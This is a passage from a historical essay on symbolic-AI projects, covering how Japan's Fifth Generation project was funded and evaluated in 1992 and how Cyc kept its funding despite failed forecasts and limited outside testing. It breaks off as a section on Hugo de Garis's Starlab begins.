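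A program with enough knowledge of its subject can avoid this, as DENDRAL did, but the LIPS figure doesn't show whether a program has that knowledge or whether its translations are right. A translation program that cannot tell whether "bank" means a riverside or a lender will make the same mistake on a faster computer. DARPA's speech researchers counted wrong words, which users would also notice, but no user of a translation program would care how many inferences it made.

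LIPS was also a poor measure for comparing computers. JIPDEC's committee estimated that one inference took from 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions, so its conversion between the two could be out by a factor of ten. And ICOT's special hardware had to outperform general-purpose machines that were improving every year. Bibel accepted that these might have caught up by the time a specialised machine was ready, although he believed that specialised designs would win in the end. Makers of LISP machines in the United States had already lost out to general-purpose computers.

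### A ministry, its money and the manufacturers

*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the project's cost at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, and says it employed around 100 young engineers. The cost was less than half the extra money DARPA spent on Strategic Computing. Japan's finance ministry draws up budgets a year at a time, so MITI could announce a ten-year plan but could not guarantee ten years of funding. The £330 million reported in the British press was therefore a forecast, though the article read as if ICOT already had the money.

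MITI hoped to show that Japan could lead in computing instead of following the United States. The manufacturers could support that aim without risking their own products. They lent ICOT staff, who were often very junior. According to Tokyo Weekender, companies hired new graduates and sent them to the institute about six months later. This arrangement suited a country where people expected to spend their careers with one employer. In the magazine's view it held young innovators back, but Bibel counted it among the project's great successes, because hundreds of young researchers learned the latest techniques and took them back to their companies and universities.

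The companies were slower to take up the technology itself. Shapiro (1992), an Israeli computer scientist who had followed the project from the start, wrote that its supporters had expected commercial applications to be well on their way after ten years, but they were not. ICOT's software ran only on its own machines, so a firm that wanted to try KL1 first needed a computer that almost nobody had. In 1981 the committee had asked for systems that could also run existing software, since customers had already invested in it, and manufacturers that wanted to keep those customers had good reason to wait.

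### The evaluation of June 1992

ICOT presented its results at a conference in Tokyo that opened on 1 June 1992, and invited foreign researchers to a workshop to evaluate the project. Shapiro called the workshop "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials who attended. One after another, members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" praised the project and urged the ministry to keep ICOT open. He broadly agreed with them, and as far as he knew they had not coordinated their speeches.

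Most of the speakers at the workshop had a stake in logic programming. Bibel, for example, had given an invited lecture at the 1981 conference and conceded that readers might consider him biased. The speakers' criticisms are therefore more informative than their praise. Most thought the hardware mattered less in the long run than the software, and some called the large investment in hardware a mistake. Bibel put the economic impact at "probably close to zero", although he expected it to grow. Shapiro judged that the applications had shown logic programming to be practical but not clearly superior to other methods. He said that ICOT's researchers had been short of time to write the applications, but that the bigger problem was that they had written them in "an artificial setup" instead of for people who needed them.

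ICOT had no users like the fleet officers who had tried out FRESH for the US Navy. To get some, Shapiro suggested that ICOT pay about fifty research groups around the world ¥10 million a year each to use its software on their own problems. The total, ¥500 million a year, would have been about a tenth of the project's average annual spending.

In his evaluation, Bibel judged the project by what he called the scientist's method, comparing the world with one in which nobody had attempted it. On that basis he called it "an outstanding success", citing the scientific results, the trained researchers and the new respect abroad for Japanese computer science. He rejected three other methods for basic research. An accountant would work out what percentage of the 1981 report's targets ICOT had met, a journalist would compare the results with what the public had been led to expect, and an economist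 would measure the economic effect.

His question is a good one, but it is very hard to answer because nobody can observe what would have happened without the project. Critics could also ask what the same researchers might have achieved with other methods. The checklist is a cruder test, but anyone can apply it. Neither Bibel nor Shapiro mentions a translator, a speech typewriter or a Go program that reached the level announced in 1981.

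MITI also decided to release all of ICOT's software for free. This matched its early talk of contributing to the world, though giving software away sacrifices little revenue if no company wants to sell it. Shapiro warned that the programs would "simply die" unless ICOT moved them to ordinary computers and supported their users. The ministry did pay for a follow-on project, which ended in March 1995. According to Tokyo Weekender, the project as a whole produced 382 patents, 2,371 technical reports and memoranda, and 100 free software packages.

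### Was basic research the goal all along?

*Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996), the best-known defence of the project, was first published in 1995 by the research institute of MITI, the project's funder. Nakamura and Shibuya argue that making Japanese industry more competitive "was never the goal", and that the main aim was to use government money for basic research that would benefit the international community.

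Colin Garvey, a historian of AI, reaches a similar view from outside the ministry. His article *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation*, in *Pacific Historical Review*, presents the project as open, international and directed at public goods, with no commercial products planned. He argues that American experts mistook it for an economic attack. His *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018) also points out that AI insiders wrote most histories of the field, usually from an American perspective. Other historians still see the project as a contest. Donahue's *The Next Generation Computer* describes a decade-long effort to overtake the American computer industry.

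Part of the defence does rest on aims that were stated at the beginning, rather than invented by MITI after the machines failed to sell. In 1981 JIPDEC's committee wrote that Japan should stop following other countries and provide the world with new technology, as a duty that came with its wealth. It recommended inviting foreign researchers, and it planned prototypes rather than products. The best evidence that outsiders understood these aims at the time is a report that Shapiro wrote in 1982 and quoted ten years later. He described a project that aimed at original research, would share its results internationally, and would refute the charge that Japan only exploited other people's knowledge.

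But the claim that competitiveness was never a goal is wrong. The committee listed meeting international competition among the purposes of the new computers. It expected the project to help Japan's computer industry and give the country "bargaining power", and it wrote that the fifth generation would ultimately supply the core computers of the 1990s. JIPDEC's *第5世代の電子計算機に関する調査研究中間成果報告* (1980), the interim report on the same study, had already defined the subject as computers for practical use in the 1990s. Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, a friendly evaluation, also praised the project's contributions to Japanese companies. It added that the project's committees and conferences had gathered ideas from around the world and quickly passed them on to those companies.

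Garvey's narrower point, that the project planned no commercial products, is more convincing. A ministry can fund basic research in the hope that its country's companies will profit later, and MITI seems to have done this. Nakamura and Shibuya described one of the project's two aims as its only aim after the other had produced little.

Bibel offered a different defence, about the applications. He wrote that the 1981 report had included a vision of knowledge engineering "for political reasons", and that the public had mistaken this vision for the project's final targets. The political motive is plausible and, if true, suggests that the planners included some of their boldest promises to win support. But Bibel's account is second-hand and came ten years later, so it is weaker evidence than Cooper's admission about his own use of Japan. The report also contradicts his claim that the public misunderstood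 it, because JIPDEC's committee gave numbers for translation, speech and Go, and labelled many of them "final target".

The committee had also said that its interim targets should serve as criteria for evaluating the project. Bibel thought a checklist would be "rather meaningless" for basic research, but the people who planned the research had asked for one. Checking the project against the targets would have shown that it succeeded in parallel computing and logic programming, but failed at or abandoned most of the applications that had made it famous. It could also have tested the assumption behind the whole plan, by showing whether faster inference had helped with translation or speech at all. In 1981 the committee had called such negative results valuable, but by 1992 the people best placed to report them were trying to persuade MITI to keep the institute open.

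By 4 June, the date on Bibel's evaluation, the ministry had already turned to the project's successor. The Korean analyst Hwang (황, 1992) reported in *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過* that a committee met on 19 and 20 May to set up this ten-year programme, called Real World Computing.

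## How Cyc kept its funding while its forecasts failed

When ICOT presented its results in 1992, Doug Lenat still expected Cyc to start learning by reading within about three years. That forecast failed, as did several later ones. Yet Cyc outlived both the Japanese project that prompted it and the American consortium that first paid for it.

### Priming the pump

Lenat designed Cyc to overcome the narrowness of expert systems. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) wrote in *CYC* that large programs were limited mainly because they broke down on problems their builders had not foreseen and took a great deal of labour to write. *Birth of a Thinking Machine*, Hiltzik's (2001) profile of Lenat for the *Los Angeles Times*, gives an example of the first problem. A medical program asked what is wrong with a rusting car is likely to answer "measles".

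To prevent such mistakes, Lenat's staff entered common sense in a logical language. In plain English, one fact and one rule might be:

- **Fact:** A car is an inanimate object.
- **Rule:** If something is an inanimate object, then it does not get diseases.

Cyc's builders call these two statements assertions. A program can work out from them that the car does not have measles. The rule comes from *Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper by Cycorp researchers.

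Letting the computer read books would have been much less work, but Lenat thought a program needed a lot of knowledge before it could learn that way. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) compared "The box is in the pen" with "The pen is in the box". Anyone who knows the usual sizes of boxes and pens can tell that the first pen is an enclosure and the second is for writing. A program without that knowledge would misread the sentences and learn nonsense from them. Lenat's solution, which he called "priming the pump", was to enter about a million assertions by hand. Cyc would then have enough knowledge to read, and whatever it read would help it to read more.

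The work was slow partly because most common-sense rules have exceptions. In an article quoted in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, David Auerbach points out that "Cats have four legs" is false for some injured cats. Cyc therefore treated most assertions as true unless other information contradicted them. It also assigned each assertion to a context, so it could store both that Dracula was a vampire and that vampires do not exist.

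The number of assertions was a poor measure of how much knowledge Cyc contained. The system covered about a thousand occupations, and the staff used one general rule that few people probably hold any two of them unless one is a type of the other. This saved them from writing a million separate rules such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". Writing them all would have made Cyc look far bigger without adding any knowledge. Lenat himself called the exact number of assertions a red herring in 1995, but he later used it in forecasts.

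### How big is common sense?

In 1983 Lenat gathered a group at Stanford to estimate the size of the job. He described the exercise in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of a meeting of expert-system pioneers. Allen Newell estimated how many things a child could commit to long-term memory by age ten. Marvin Minsky of MIT started from the number of words in a dictionary, and the computer scientist Alan Kay started from encyclopedia articles. They all arrived at about a million rules, and Lenat concluded that he could finish in less than ten years.

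By 2018 Cyc had about 25 million rules. Lenat said that the estimates had been about ten times too low and "all off in exactly the same direction", and that he might not have started if he had known the true size. All three methods counted the things a person knows about rather than the rules a program needs to reason about them, so they weren't independent checks. The estimate of a million was quite close as a count of things, since Cyc had about 1.5 million terms in 2018, but it needed roughly 17 rules for each term.

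The first published plan was also based on a simple calculation. According to Yuxi Liu's critical history of the project, *Cyc* (2025), the team planned to encode 400 encyclopedia articles, one of each kind, by 1988. By 1993 it would encode 30,000, mostly by copying and editing earlier entries, and Cyc would then be ready for AI research and commercial use. Most articles were one paragraph long, and a paragraph took one person about a day. At 200 working days a year, 30,000 articles would take 150 person-years, or seven and a half years for a staff of 20.

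This was a reasonable way to estimate how long it would take to encode an encyclopedia. But within about five years the team had decided that Cyc mainly needed the knowledge that encyclopedia writers leave out because every reader already has it. The number of paragraphs in an encyclopedia is little help in estimating how much of this knowledge there is.

### The forecasts and what happened

The table compares Lenat's main forecasts and claims with later evidence.

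| Year | What Lenat expected or said | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | AI research and commercial uses from 1993 | In 1995 a few prototypes worked, but most applications had not begun |
| 1990 | Enough knowledge by about 1995 for Cyc to learn by reading | In 1995 Cyc was still only "moving toward" that point |
| 1995 | "Very high" hopes for language understanding and machine learning within ten years | In 2005 Lenat still hoped that Cyc would eventually read unassisted |
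| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007 | About 5 million after more than 25 years of work, and about 30 million by the early 2020s |
| 2016 | The "doneness" of Cyc, apart from mostly specialist knowledge | In 2018 most of the staff were helping Cyc to understand language, including text on the web |
| 2018 | In less than five years, enough knowledge to ask for more as a person would | In 2023 people still checked every assertion by hand |

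Liu takes the 1990 and 2001 forecasts from Lenat's publications and press interviews. Lenat's 1995 paper confirms that he had expected Cyc to start learning from text in the mid-1990s. The 2016 remark was more modest than it sounds. Lenat made it in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) while explaining why a company called Lucid was starting to sell the technology, and he added that there was still work to do.

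By 1995, Lenat's team had entered about a million assertions by hand, the number he had set out to reach, yet Cyc could not read well enough to teach itself. Lenat could have taken this as evidence against his theory as well as his schedule, but he kept raising the number he thought necessary. According to Liu, a 1991 press report put the turning point at 10 million facts, and in 2015 Lenat described the pump as 95 per cent primed with 15 million assertions. Any large project may have to revise its estimates, but if the required number keeps rising, no result can show that the method doesn't work.

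Lenat was much slower to revise his estimate of the time left. His forecasts in the table all put the next big advance at most ten years away, even after three decades of work. He was more cautious in 2005, when he told MIT Technology Review that Cyc could easily take another two decades to become part of countless other programs.

The 2001 forecast had the least support. Cyc then held 1.4 million assertions, and the first million had taken about 100 person-years. At that rate, 100 million would take 10,000 person-years, or about 150 years for Cycorp's staff of 65. Liu reports that Lenat expected volunteers on the internet to do most of the work, using a free version called OpenCyc. But Cycorp was still preparing to release OpenCyc that summer, so he had little evidence that volunteers could or would do it. He seems to have made the forecast to reporters rather than as a condition of any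 contract.

It is harder to say whether Lenat believed his early forecasts. In 1995 he wrote that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd had started in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success". If he thought so at the time, the 1985 plan overstated his confidence. But in 2018 he remembered thinking that ten years would be enough. Both are recollections, which are weaker evidence than a private estimate written in 1984 would be.

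Liu puts Cyc's totals at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, more than 13 times the labour in the 1985 plan. In 2018, Lenat also put the cost at $200 million, including $40 to $50 million from the MCC years. Estimates of early spending differ. Hiltzik reported a total of $50 million as late as 2001, while Cycorp says on its website that $100 million went into Cyc in its first decade.

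Computers that learn from text did arrive in Lenat's lifetime, but they used machine learning without a large store of knowledge, an approach he had dismissed as a "free lunch". According to Liu, Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus judged in Lenat's last paper, written in 2023, that ChatGPT and Google's Bard were often better than Cyc at understanding language.

### Ten years of company money

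MCC's chief executive was Bobby Inman, a retired admiral who had worked at the National Security Agency and the CIA. He visited Lenat at Stanford and recruited him as the consortium's principal scientist. Lenat told the Computer History Museum that MCC took no government money until its last few years, though many people assumed otherwise because of Inman's career. Congress did help MCC with a 1984 law that gave companies protection from antitrust suits if they did research together.

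About 20 large companies each paid MCC $2 to $3 million a year, for an annual total of $40 to $50 million. Cyc received about one year's total over the decade, or roughly a tenth of the consortium's money.

The companies had agreed to pay for risky research that might take five to ten years or longer to produce anything useful, which suited Lenat's ten-year plan well. His managers had to report to MCC only once or twice a year. In return for their funding, the companies received each new version of the knowledge base and could send employees to work at MCC for 6 to 18 months.

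At the 2018 meeting, the moderator, Burton Grad, suggested that the companies had been paying for services. "That's probably how they thought of it," Lenat answered. He had seen them as a "solid guaranteed funding source" for work with no immediate application. Both sides could be satisfied as long as the companies valued the training and early access.

The companies' fear of Japan faded in the mid-1990s, and Lenat said they became more afraid of mutual fund managers. MCC then cut its technical staff without cutting its administration. A ten-person purchasing department had made sense when MCC employed 450 people, but with 100 technical staff it became a heavy cost for every remaining project. Cyc left at the end of 1994, and Lenat believed MCC declared bankruptcy in 2000.

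### Spies, hospitals and a party in Austin

Apple and Microsoft, which had supported Cyc at MCC, kept paying for Cycorp's first couple of years. Cycorp wanted to grow, so it turned to the government and won its first substantial contract in 1996. It joined a DARPA programme on large knowledge bases, did well enough to join others, and later worked for the intelligence agencies. Lenat said in 2018 that government work had provided most of the company's money until about 2011 or 2012, though MIT Technology Review had put the share at half in 2005. Other funders included the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft.

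Some of the government work had little to do with teaching a computer common sense. Liu describes a terrorism database, started in 2004, that covered more than 2,000 people and 6,500 attacks. Users could ask it questions in English, but they had to choose from the system's interpretations of their question before getting an answer.

Companies supplied most of Cyc's funding from about 2012 and all of it by 2018. They paid to license Cyc, usually after 6 to 18 months of work to adapt it. The Cleveland Clinic used it to find suitable patients for medical studies. Accenture, a consulting firm, used it for a chatbot at a festival party in Austin. Guests told the chatbot about their interests, and it recommended some of about 700 things to see and do.

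Lenat chose paid work that would also add to Cyc's general knowledge. For the Cleveland Clinic, his staff had to add a rule to Cyc that when something pinches a tube, pressure builds up behind the blockage. They wrote the rule in general terms so that Cyc could later apply it to oil wells, whereas a list of terrorist attacks has much less use elsewhere.

In 2005 Lenat admitted that Cycorp had to "tack with the funding winds", and that perhaps half its funding moved the project in the direction it needed to go. By 2018 he was more positive and described the balance as "80/80, not 50/50", meaning that most of the work served both the customer and the long-term goal. Cycorp had earned about $150 million since leaving MCC. By Lenat's own estimates, between $75 million and $120 million of that would have advanced the long-term goal. According to Liu, Lenat said in 2019 that Cyc already had 95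 per cent of the knowledge it used to answer queries for the Cleveland project.

### Why missing the dates cost so little

Cycorp's customers paid for particular jobs, and they could judge the results regardless of when Cyc would learn to read. If a hospital's search tool found the right patients, the hospital had what it paid for. Lenat's forecasts described a product that none of these customers had ordered, so he broke no contract when a forecast failed.

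Cyc's early funders were also gone before they could do much about its failed forecasts. MCC was already shrinking in the mid-1990s, when Cyc was supposed to start reading. DARPA's managers had not paid for the first decade and had their own projects to worry about. Lenat stayed with Cyc for almost 40 years while its funders changed, unlike the Strategic Computing officials, who made their promises and then left while Congress kept paying.

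No shareholder could remove Lenat, either, because he owned about 90 per cent of Cycorp's shares. MIT Technology Review described the company as owned by its employees and "answerable only to Cycorp", but in practice it answered to him. It had no debt, and no outside investors after one of its employees bought MCC's 5 per cent stake.

Cyc was also cheap, at about $6 million a year on average, while Strategic Computing cost DARPA about $100 million a year. Cycorp saved money by hiring philosophers, who cost less than computer scientists and, Lenat said, learned the logical language more easily. Only one or two per cent of the staff left each year.

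Cyc's distant goal probably helped to keep its staff. Advanced Decision Systems, which had written planning software for DARPA's robot vehicle, also relied on contracts and took no outside investment. Its only long-term aim was to build good decision-making software. One of its founders, Brian McCune, told the 2018 meeting that after a successful spin-off in 1988, every new employee wanted to start the next one. The research group kept shrinking, and the company was sold in 1991 for about $10 million. Teknowledge, which had built one of DARPA's expert system shells, had investors and was publicly traded, and later relied mainly on DARPA contracts. It went bankrupt in 2013. These two cases are weak evidence that contracts alone did not keep Cycorp in business.

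### The case for patience

Lenat believed that other expert system companies had failed partly because they always needed something to sell soon. None could spend years writing down common sense, even if all of them would have benefited from it. He called Cyc "a 20-year detour to pull the mattress off the road" so that the traffic could move again. On this view, keeping the work going mattered more than the missed dates, and paid jobs were a sensible way to do that. A venture capital fund or a government programme would probably have forced him to stop or build something smaller.

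In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" and praised Lenat's tenacity, although Wolfram had never managed to use the system himself. Benjamin Kuipers, a University of Texas computer scientist who had advised the project and disagreed with some of its methods, told Hiltzik that Lenat "was the guy with the guts to do this".

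The defence of Cyc holds for its funding. Lenat pursued a long-term idea without spending public money on the scale of Strategic Computing or risking investors' savings, and Cycorp's customers seem to have got useful software. Patience is harder to defend as a scientific method, because researchers need to decide what result would make them stop or change course. MCC did not require Lenat to specify such a result, and Cycorp's customers had no reason to. He could have specified one himself in 1995, when the first million assertions had not enabled Cyc to learn on its own.

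In 2018 Grad asked Lenat what would happen to Cycorp if a bus hit him. Lenat replied that the company could carry on without him, and that most of its commercial customers didn't deal with him anyway. He died in 2023. Cycorp now advertises products for hospital operations and supply chains on its website.

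## What outsiders could and could not test in Cyc

Anyone could check Lenat's forecasts once their dates had passed. It was much harder to check what Cyc could do in a given year, because few people outside MCC and Cycorp ever used it freely. Researchers had already had trouble checking what an earlier program of Lenat's could do, and they published a complaint about it in August 1984, a month after work on Cyc began.

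### The dispute over AM

AM, short for Automated Mathematician, was Lenat's doctoral project at Stanford. He gave it some elementary ideas about sets and 243 rules of thumb for forming new ideas and judging how interesting they were. AM kept a scored list of possible tasks and always worked on the one with the highest score. If a concept had very few examples, for instance, AM could follow a rule to look for a broader version of it. The program arrived at prime numbers in this way, and in 1977 the thesis won Lenat the Computers and Thought Award, a major prize in AI.

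Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that the published description of AM could not explain these results. Some of the rules were too vague to program. For example, one rule rated a certain kind of conjecture as interesting if it was "frequently used", but gave no number. Ritchie and Hanna also suspected that AM chose its tasks in a more complicated way than Lenat had described, but nobody could check because he had not published the code. They complained more broadly that AI researchers built impressive programs without stating clearly which ideas made them work, so others had nothing to build on.

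Lenat and John Seely Brown replied the same year, attributing most of the criticisms to misreading or to details lost when Lenat turned code into short English phrases. But they admitted that the thesis contained some "genuine inconsistencies", and Lenat conceded that he should have provided the code. In a 1982 draft of the reply, he had also explained that the 243 rules were really about 150 blocks of code, some of them very large. He maintained that AM did choose its tasks as simply as he had described.

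The most useful part of the reply was a new explanation of why AM worked. AM stored its concepts as short LISP programs and made new concepts by altering them. LISP is so close to mathematics that a small change to a program for one mathematical function often produces another meaningful function. When Lenat tried the same method on rules of thumb, he mostly got nonsense. So AM owed part of its success to LISP. Lenat and Brown wrote that they had not seen how much knowledge the "trivial" code contained until they worked on their reply to the critics.

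Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, later called AM a success that was also a "methodological failure", because nobody had done follow-up studies of what caused its successes and failures. Lenat often said he had lost the code. After his death, others found it in his folder in the backups of Stanford's AI laboratory, though this does not prove that he knew it was there.

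### Vaughan Pratt's visit

MCC restricted who could use Cyc. Phil Goetz wrote in a newsgroup exchange that the system was free, but that users had to sign a nondisclosure agreement and have good enough computer security (Goetz and Sandvik, 1994). He had asked for a copy about seven months earlier, to use in interactive fiction. MCC promised to send the forms, but they never came.

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, got further in 1994, when he had a two-and-a-half-hour session with Cyc, supervised by one of its engineers. (Hiltzik misdates the visit to 1984.) The student paper *CYC: Building HAL* (Stoffer, 2000) gives an example from the long list of questions Pratt had prepared: what is the difference in height between Tom and Harry, if Dick is 3 inches shorter than Tom but 2 inches taller than Harry? Pratt never got to ask it. He was impressed when Cyc found inconsistencies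 between databases, but it got stuck on questions much simpler than the one about height, such as "Can people run?"

Hal Finney (2001) summarised Pratt's report in a mailing-list post and described a knowledge base full of gaps. It contained the fact that bread is food but not that bread isn't a drink. Cyc could give the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes. It had the facts that lack of food causes hunger and that people can die of starvation, but nothing connected hunger with starvation. It seemed to Finney that Cyc could answer a question only if someone had typed in that particular fact.

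Pratt gave no score, and one short session with an unfinished system could not show how much common sense it lacked. He also couldn't always tell a missing fact from one the program had failed to find. "Cyc didn't know what it knew," he told Hiltzik. Cycorp's programmers later told him they had fixed the search problem, but Finney found no sign that they had invited him or anyone else to check the fix. In Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002), Pratt was still one of the few independent experts who had questioned Cyc.

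### Tests that came with money

Cyc did much better in a test the Pentagon ran in July 1998 as part of DARPA's High Performance Knowledge Bases programme. Hiltzik reports that Cyc and a dozen other AI systems took part. Each team received 300 pages of difficult material to enter into its system and then had to answer complicated strategic questions. Hiltzik writes that Cyc scored better than all the others combined, "according to the company". Stanford Magazine also reports that Cycorp won easily.

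This was an outside test in that Cycorp did not set the questions. The comparison with rivals is less reliable because it comes from Cycorp. According to participants' accounts, Cycorp was also part of a team led by Teknowledge, so other groups deserve part of the credit.

Another member of Finney's mailing list thought that the result, if the Pentagon had run the test in good faith, was strong evidence that Cyc was much better than its competitors. Finney replied that the result was consistent with what Pratt had seen. Cyc was good at combining facts once it had them, and its staff had years of practice at entering them. A team that gets the material in advance can fill the gaps that matter for the test, so such a test doesn't measure common sense, which people use when nobody has supplied the material.

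The same limit applies to the two other known evaluations. In DARPA's Rapid Knowledge Formation programme, Cycorp and SRI International, a research institute in California, led rival teams. Their software was meant to let biologists enter textbook knowledge without a logician's help. The programme tested how easily an expert could add to Cyc, rather than how much Cyc already contained.

Project Halo, which Paul Allen's company Vulcan paid for in the early 2000s, was closer to an ordinary exam. Cycorp, SRI and a German firm called Ontoprise each encoded about 70 pages of a chemistry syllabus for advanced American school pupils. Their systems answered questions the teams had not seen, and chemists graded both the answers and the explanations. According to the results Vulcan and the teams published in 2004, all three systems did about as well as the median human candidate. Cyc therefore had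 no obvious advantage over two systems that lacked its huge store of common sense. But an exam on 70 pages of chemistry may not need much common sense, so this is only weak evidence that the store was useless.

### What critics could learn from the design

Outsiders could also study the design, which Lenat and his colleague Ramanathan Guha described in a book and several papers around 1990. *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, a philosopher's critique (Copeland, 1997), looked at how Cyc would handle a standard puzzle. The task is to work out whether Freda is dead after an assassin loads a gun, waits two minutes and shoots her at point-blank range.

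Cyc needs two default rules here. Loaded guns normally stay loaded, and living people normally stay alive. The first rule implies that the gun was loaded and Freda died. But the second allows a story in which she is still alive, so the gun must somehow have become unloaded. Each story breaks one default. Guha proposed that Cyc should choose the story with the fewest changes for which it knew no possible cause. Cyc had a rule that shooting people kills them but knew no cause for the gun's unloading, so it would choose the story in which Freda died.

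Copeland pointed out that this works only until someone adds the rule to Cyc that taking the bullets out of a gun unloads it. Both changes then have a known cause, and the method gives no basis for choosing between them. This is a serious objection to a system that is supposed to improve as people add common sense. However, Copeland could not say how often the problem arose in practice, because he was working from publications and not the running program.

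In 1990, Lenat and Guha gave Cyc a 50 to 60 per cent chance of success, and thought that failure might show whether the whole approach of reasoning with symbols was flawed. Copeland replied that the project might collapse because the task was so hard, and that people would then learn little from its failure.

### The evaluation that Davis proposed

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who works on common-sense reasoning, was a more sympathetic critic because he wanted computers to have the kind of knowledge Lenat was collecting. In a 2015 survey of the field, he and Gary Marcus complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc's contents and abilities. Davis discussed why in *Evaluating CYC* (2016) and suggested a remedy.

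By then, researchers could inspect versions of Cyc. The 2012 release of OpenCyc, the free version, contained about 239,000 concepts and 2 million facts, though most of the facts only placed things in categories. Researchers could also license a larger version with 5 million facts. Yet few people outside Cycorp used either. Davis found this extraordinary, and compared it to mathematicians ignoring the standard algebra software and trying to extract formulas from Wikipedia. He reported that most AI researchers regarded Cyc as an elaborate failure, but he did not think they had the evidence to know.

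Davis saw that Cyc was unusually hard to test. Testers can grade a translation program on a sample of its translations, but Cyc had no single job, so outsiders could not tell which questions were fair. Testers often measure precision, the share of a system's statements that are true, but this was the wrong measure for Cyc because people had written its statements by hand and nearly all of them were probably true. Pratt's visit had shown weakness in recall, the share of all the relevant knowledge that a system has. Calculating Cyc's recall would require a complete list of common-sense knowledge, which nobody has.

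Davis therefore suggested drawing questions from several imperfect collections, including inferences that readers make when they follow a short story. For each question, the evaluators would ask:

- Does Cyc contain the knowledge it needs?
- If so, can it reach the answer? If it can't, is its reasoning too weak, is it too slow, or does it prefer a wrong answer?
- If the knowledge is missing, how much work would it take to add it without spoiling other answers?

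These questions would have separated the two explanations that Pratt could not always tell apart. Davis also wanted outsiders to examine one or two subjects in depth and see how easily a newcomer could learn the system, but he did not want to grade Cyc. He asked Cycorp to publish an overview, a good collection of worked examples and any results from its internal tests. Cycorp probably had such results, because *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0* (Whitten, 1996) lists an employee who was designing test suites for the knowledge base and its reasoning software.

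Davis roughly estimated that the outside evaluation would need four or five experts for several months each, spread over about two years, plus some consultants and a couple of months of a Cycorp employee's time. Even if that came to five person-years, it would have been 0.25 per cent of the labour that went into Cyc.

Cycorp's staff later used Cyc to generate CycIC, a public set of common-sense questions for testing other AI systems. Davis (2020), in *Question templates in the CycIC training set*, found 639 questions about a woman called April who returns a missed call some hours later. There are only 288 combinations of a starting hour and a delay of 1 to 12 hours, so many were near copies, and one question appeared eight times word for word. In another 673, one character bets another that, say, no lake is a crab. The person making the bet nearly always wins, so a program can usually answer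 correctly without knowing anything about lakes. Davis concluded that Cyc had a huge catalogue of categories and "a random collection of inference techniques". That may be too harsh, since a good system can produce a poor set of questions. But Cycorp had published so little else that critics had to judge Cyc by whatever they could find.

### Two applications in the open

The best-documented uses of Cyc are the terrorism database and the patient search at the Cleveland Clinic. Both let people search a large set of records by asking questions in something close to ordinary English. An analyst or a doctor could check the answers against the records. Both systems were evidently good enough for somebody to pay for them.

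They don't show whether common sense made the difference. A database with a well-designed search form can also find heart patients who had a certain operation and then a certain infection. To isolate Cyc's contribution, someone would have had to give the same users the same questions with an ordinary search tool, and nobody is known to have done so. Lenat's claim that Cyc already held 95 per cent of the knowledge it used for the clinic's queries supports his case, but the figure was his own, and Cyc may not have needed all the knowledge it used.

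These may not have been Cyc's best applications either. Lenat told the Computer History Museum in 2018 that his more successful clients wanted "to keep things quiet". If so, the applications outsiders saw made Cyc look worse than it was, but outsiders had no way to tell. As Davis put it, the customers must have been reasonably satisfied, since they had kept paying for 30 years, but that is hard to interpret without knowing what they used Cyc for.

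### Why so little came out

Trade secrecy is a major reason outsiders could test so little of Cyc. Cycorp made its money by licensing Cyc and kept its reasoning software's code secret. It became more closed as it came to depend on companies. Around 2015, when it was turning to commercial work, it took down most of its public documentation. In early 2017 it stopped distributing OpenCyc, saying that people were mistaking this fragment for the full system. The concern was fair, since the first version of OpenCyc was to include only about 60,000 of Cyc's 1.5 million assertions, but Cycorp could have addressed it by letting outsiders test all of Cyc. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) still advertised Cyc as "transparent", meaning that it could show the reasoning behind an answer. This helps a user check one answer, but not estimate how often Cyc's answers are right.

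Classified work explains less of the silence about Cyc. It accounts for why outsiders weren't told what Cyc did for the intelligence agencies after 1996, but not why they weren't told whether Cyc could work out that Tom is taller than Harry. The nondisclosure agreements came before the classified work, when Cyc's sponsors were mostly companies. Lenat was reluctant to share code even earlier, when he was a graduate student working on AM and had no customers.

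He did not object to outside tests in general either, since he entered the Pentagon's competition and Project Halo. He was scornful of academics who looked for a simple, elegant theory of intelligence, and no results for Cyc appeared on the field's public benchmarks. In each test that Cycorp did enter, a funder was paying and the staff had time to add the relevant knowledge first, whereas Pratt's questions came with neither funding nor time to prepare.

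That pattern fits a fear of bad results, which Finney suspected. He called Pratt's report "a pretty big black eye" for the project. The pattern fits equally well with a small company spending its time on the work that paid. Evidence such as an internal memo or unpublished scores could distinguish the two explanations, but none has become public. The available evidence best supports commercial secrecy added to an old personal habit, and anything beyond that is conjecture.

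Marcus told MIT Technology Review in 2016 that Cyc was "a serious effort" and that he was eager to see what would emerge. He later wrote *From Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* with Cyc's founder (Lenat and Marcus, 2023). The paper argued that chatbots produce plausible rather than correct answers, and that a trustworthy system would have to combine them with formal reasoning like Cyc's. It did not provide the evaluation that Marcus and Davis had asked for.

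No funder is known to have required a public test of Cyc's common sense. MCC's member companies could try Cyc themselves, so they had little need for a public report. Commercial customers cared about their own applications, and some did not want competitors to hear about them. DARPA did require tests and let others read about them, but the tests measured progress on its programmes' goal, building large knowledge bases quickly. Lenat's original sponsors were the ones concerned with whether Cyc had common sense, but from about 1996 most of his money came from government contracts.

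## How publicity ran ahead of results at Starlab

Lenat published too little for outsiders to judge Cyc, but Hugo de Garis described his artificial brain in detail, down to the number of chips, in talks, interviews and long technical papers. However, the figure he put first was the number of artificial neurons, which measured how much the machine could hold in memory, not what it had done.

### Evolving a brain in pieces

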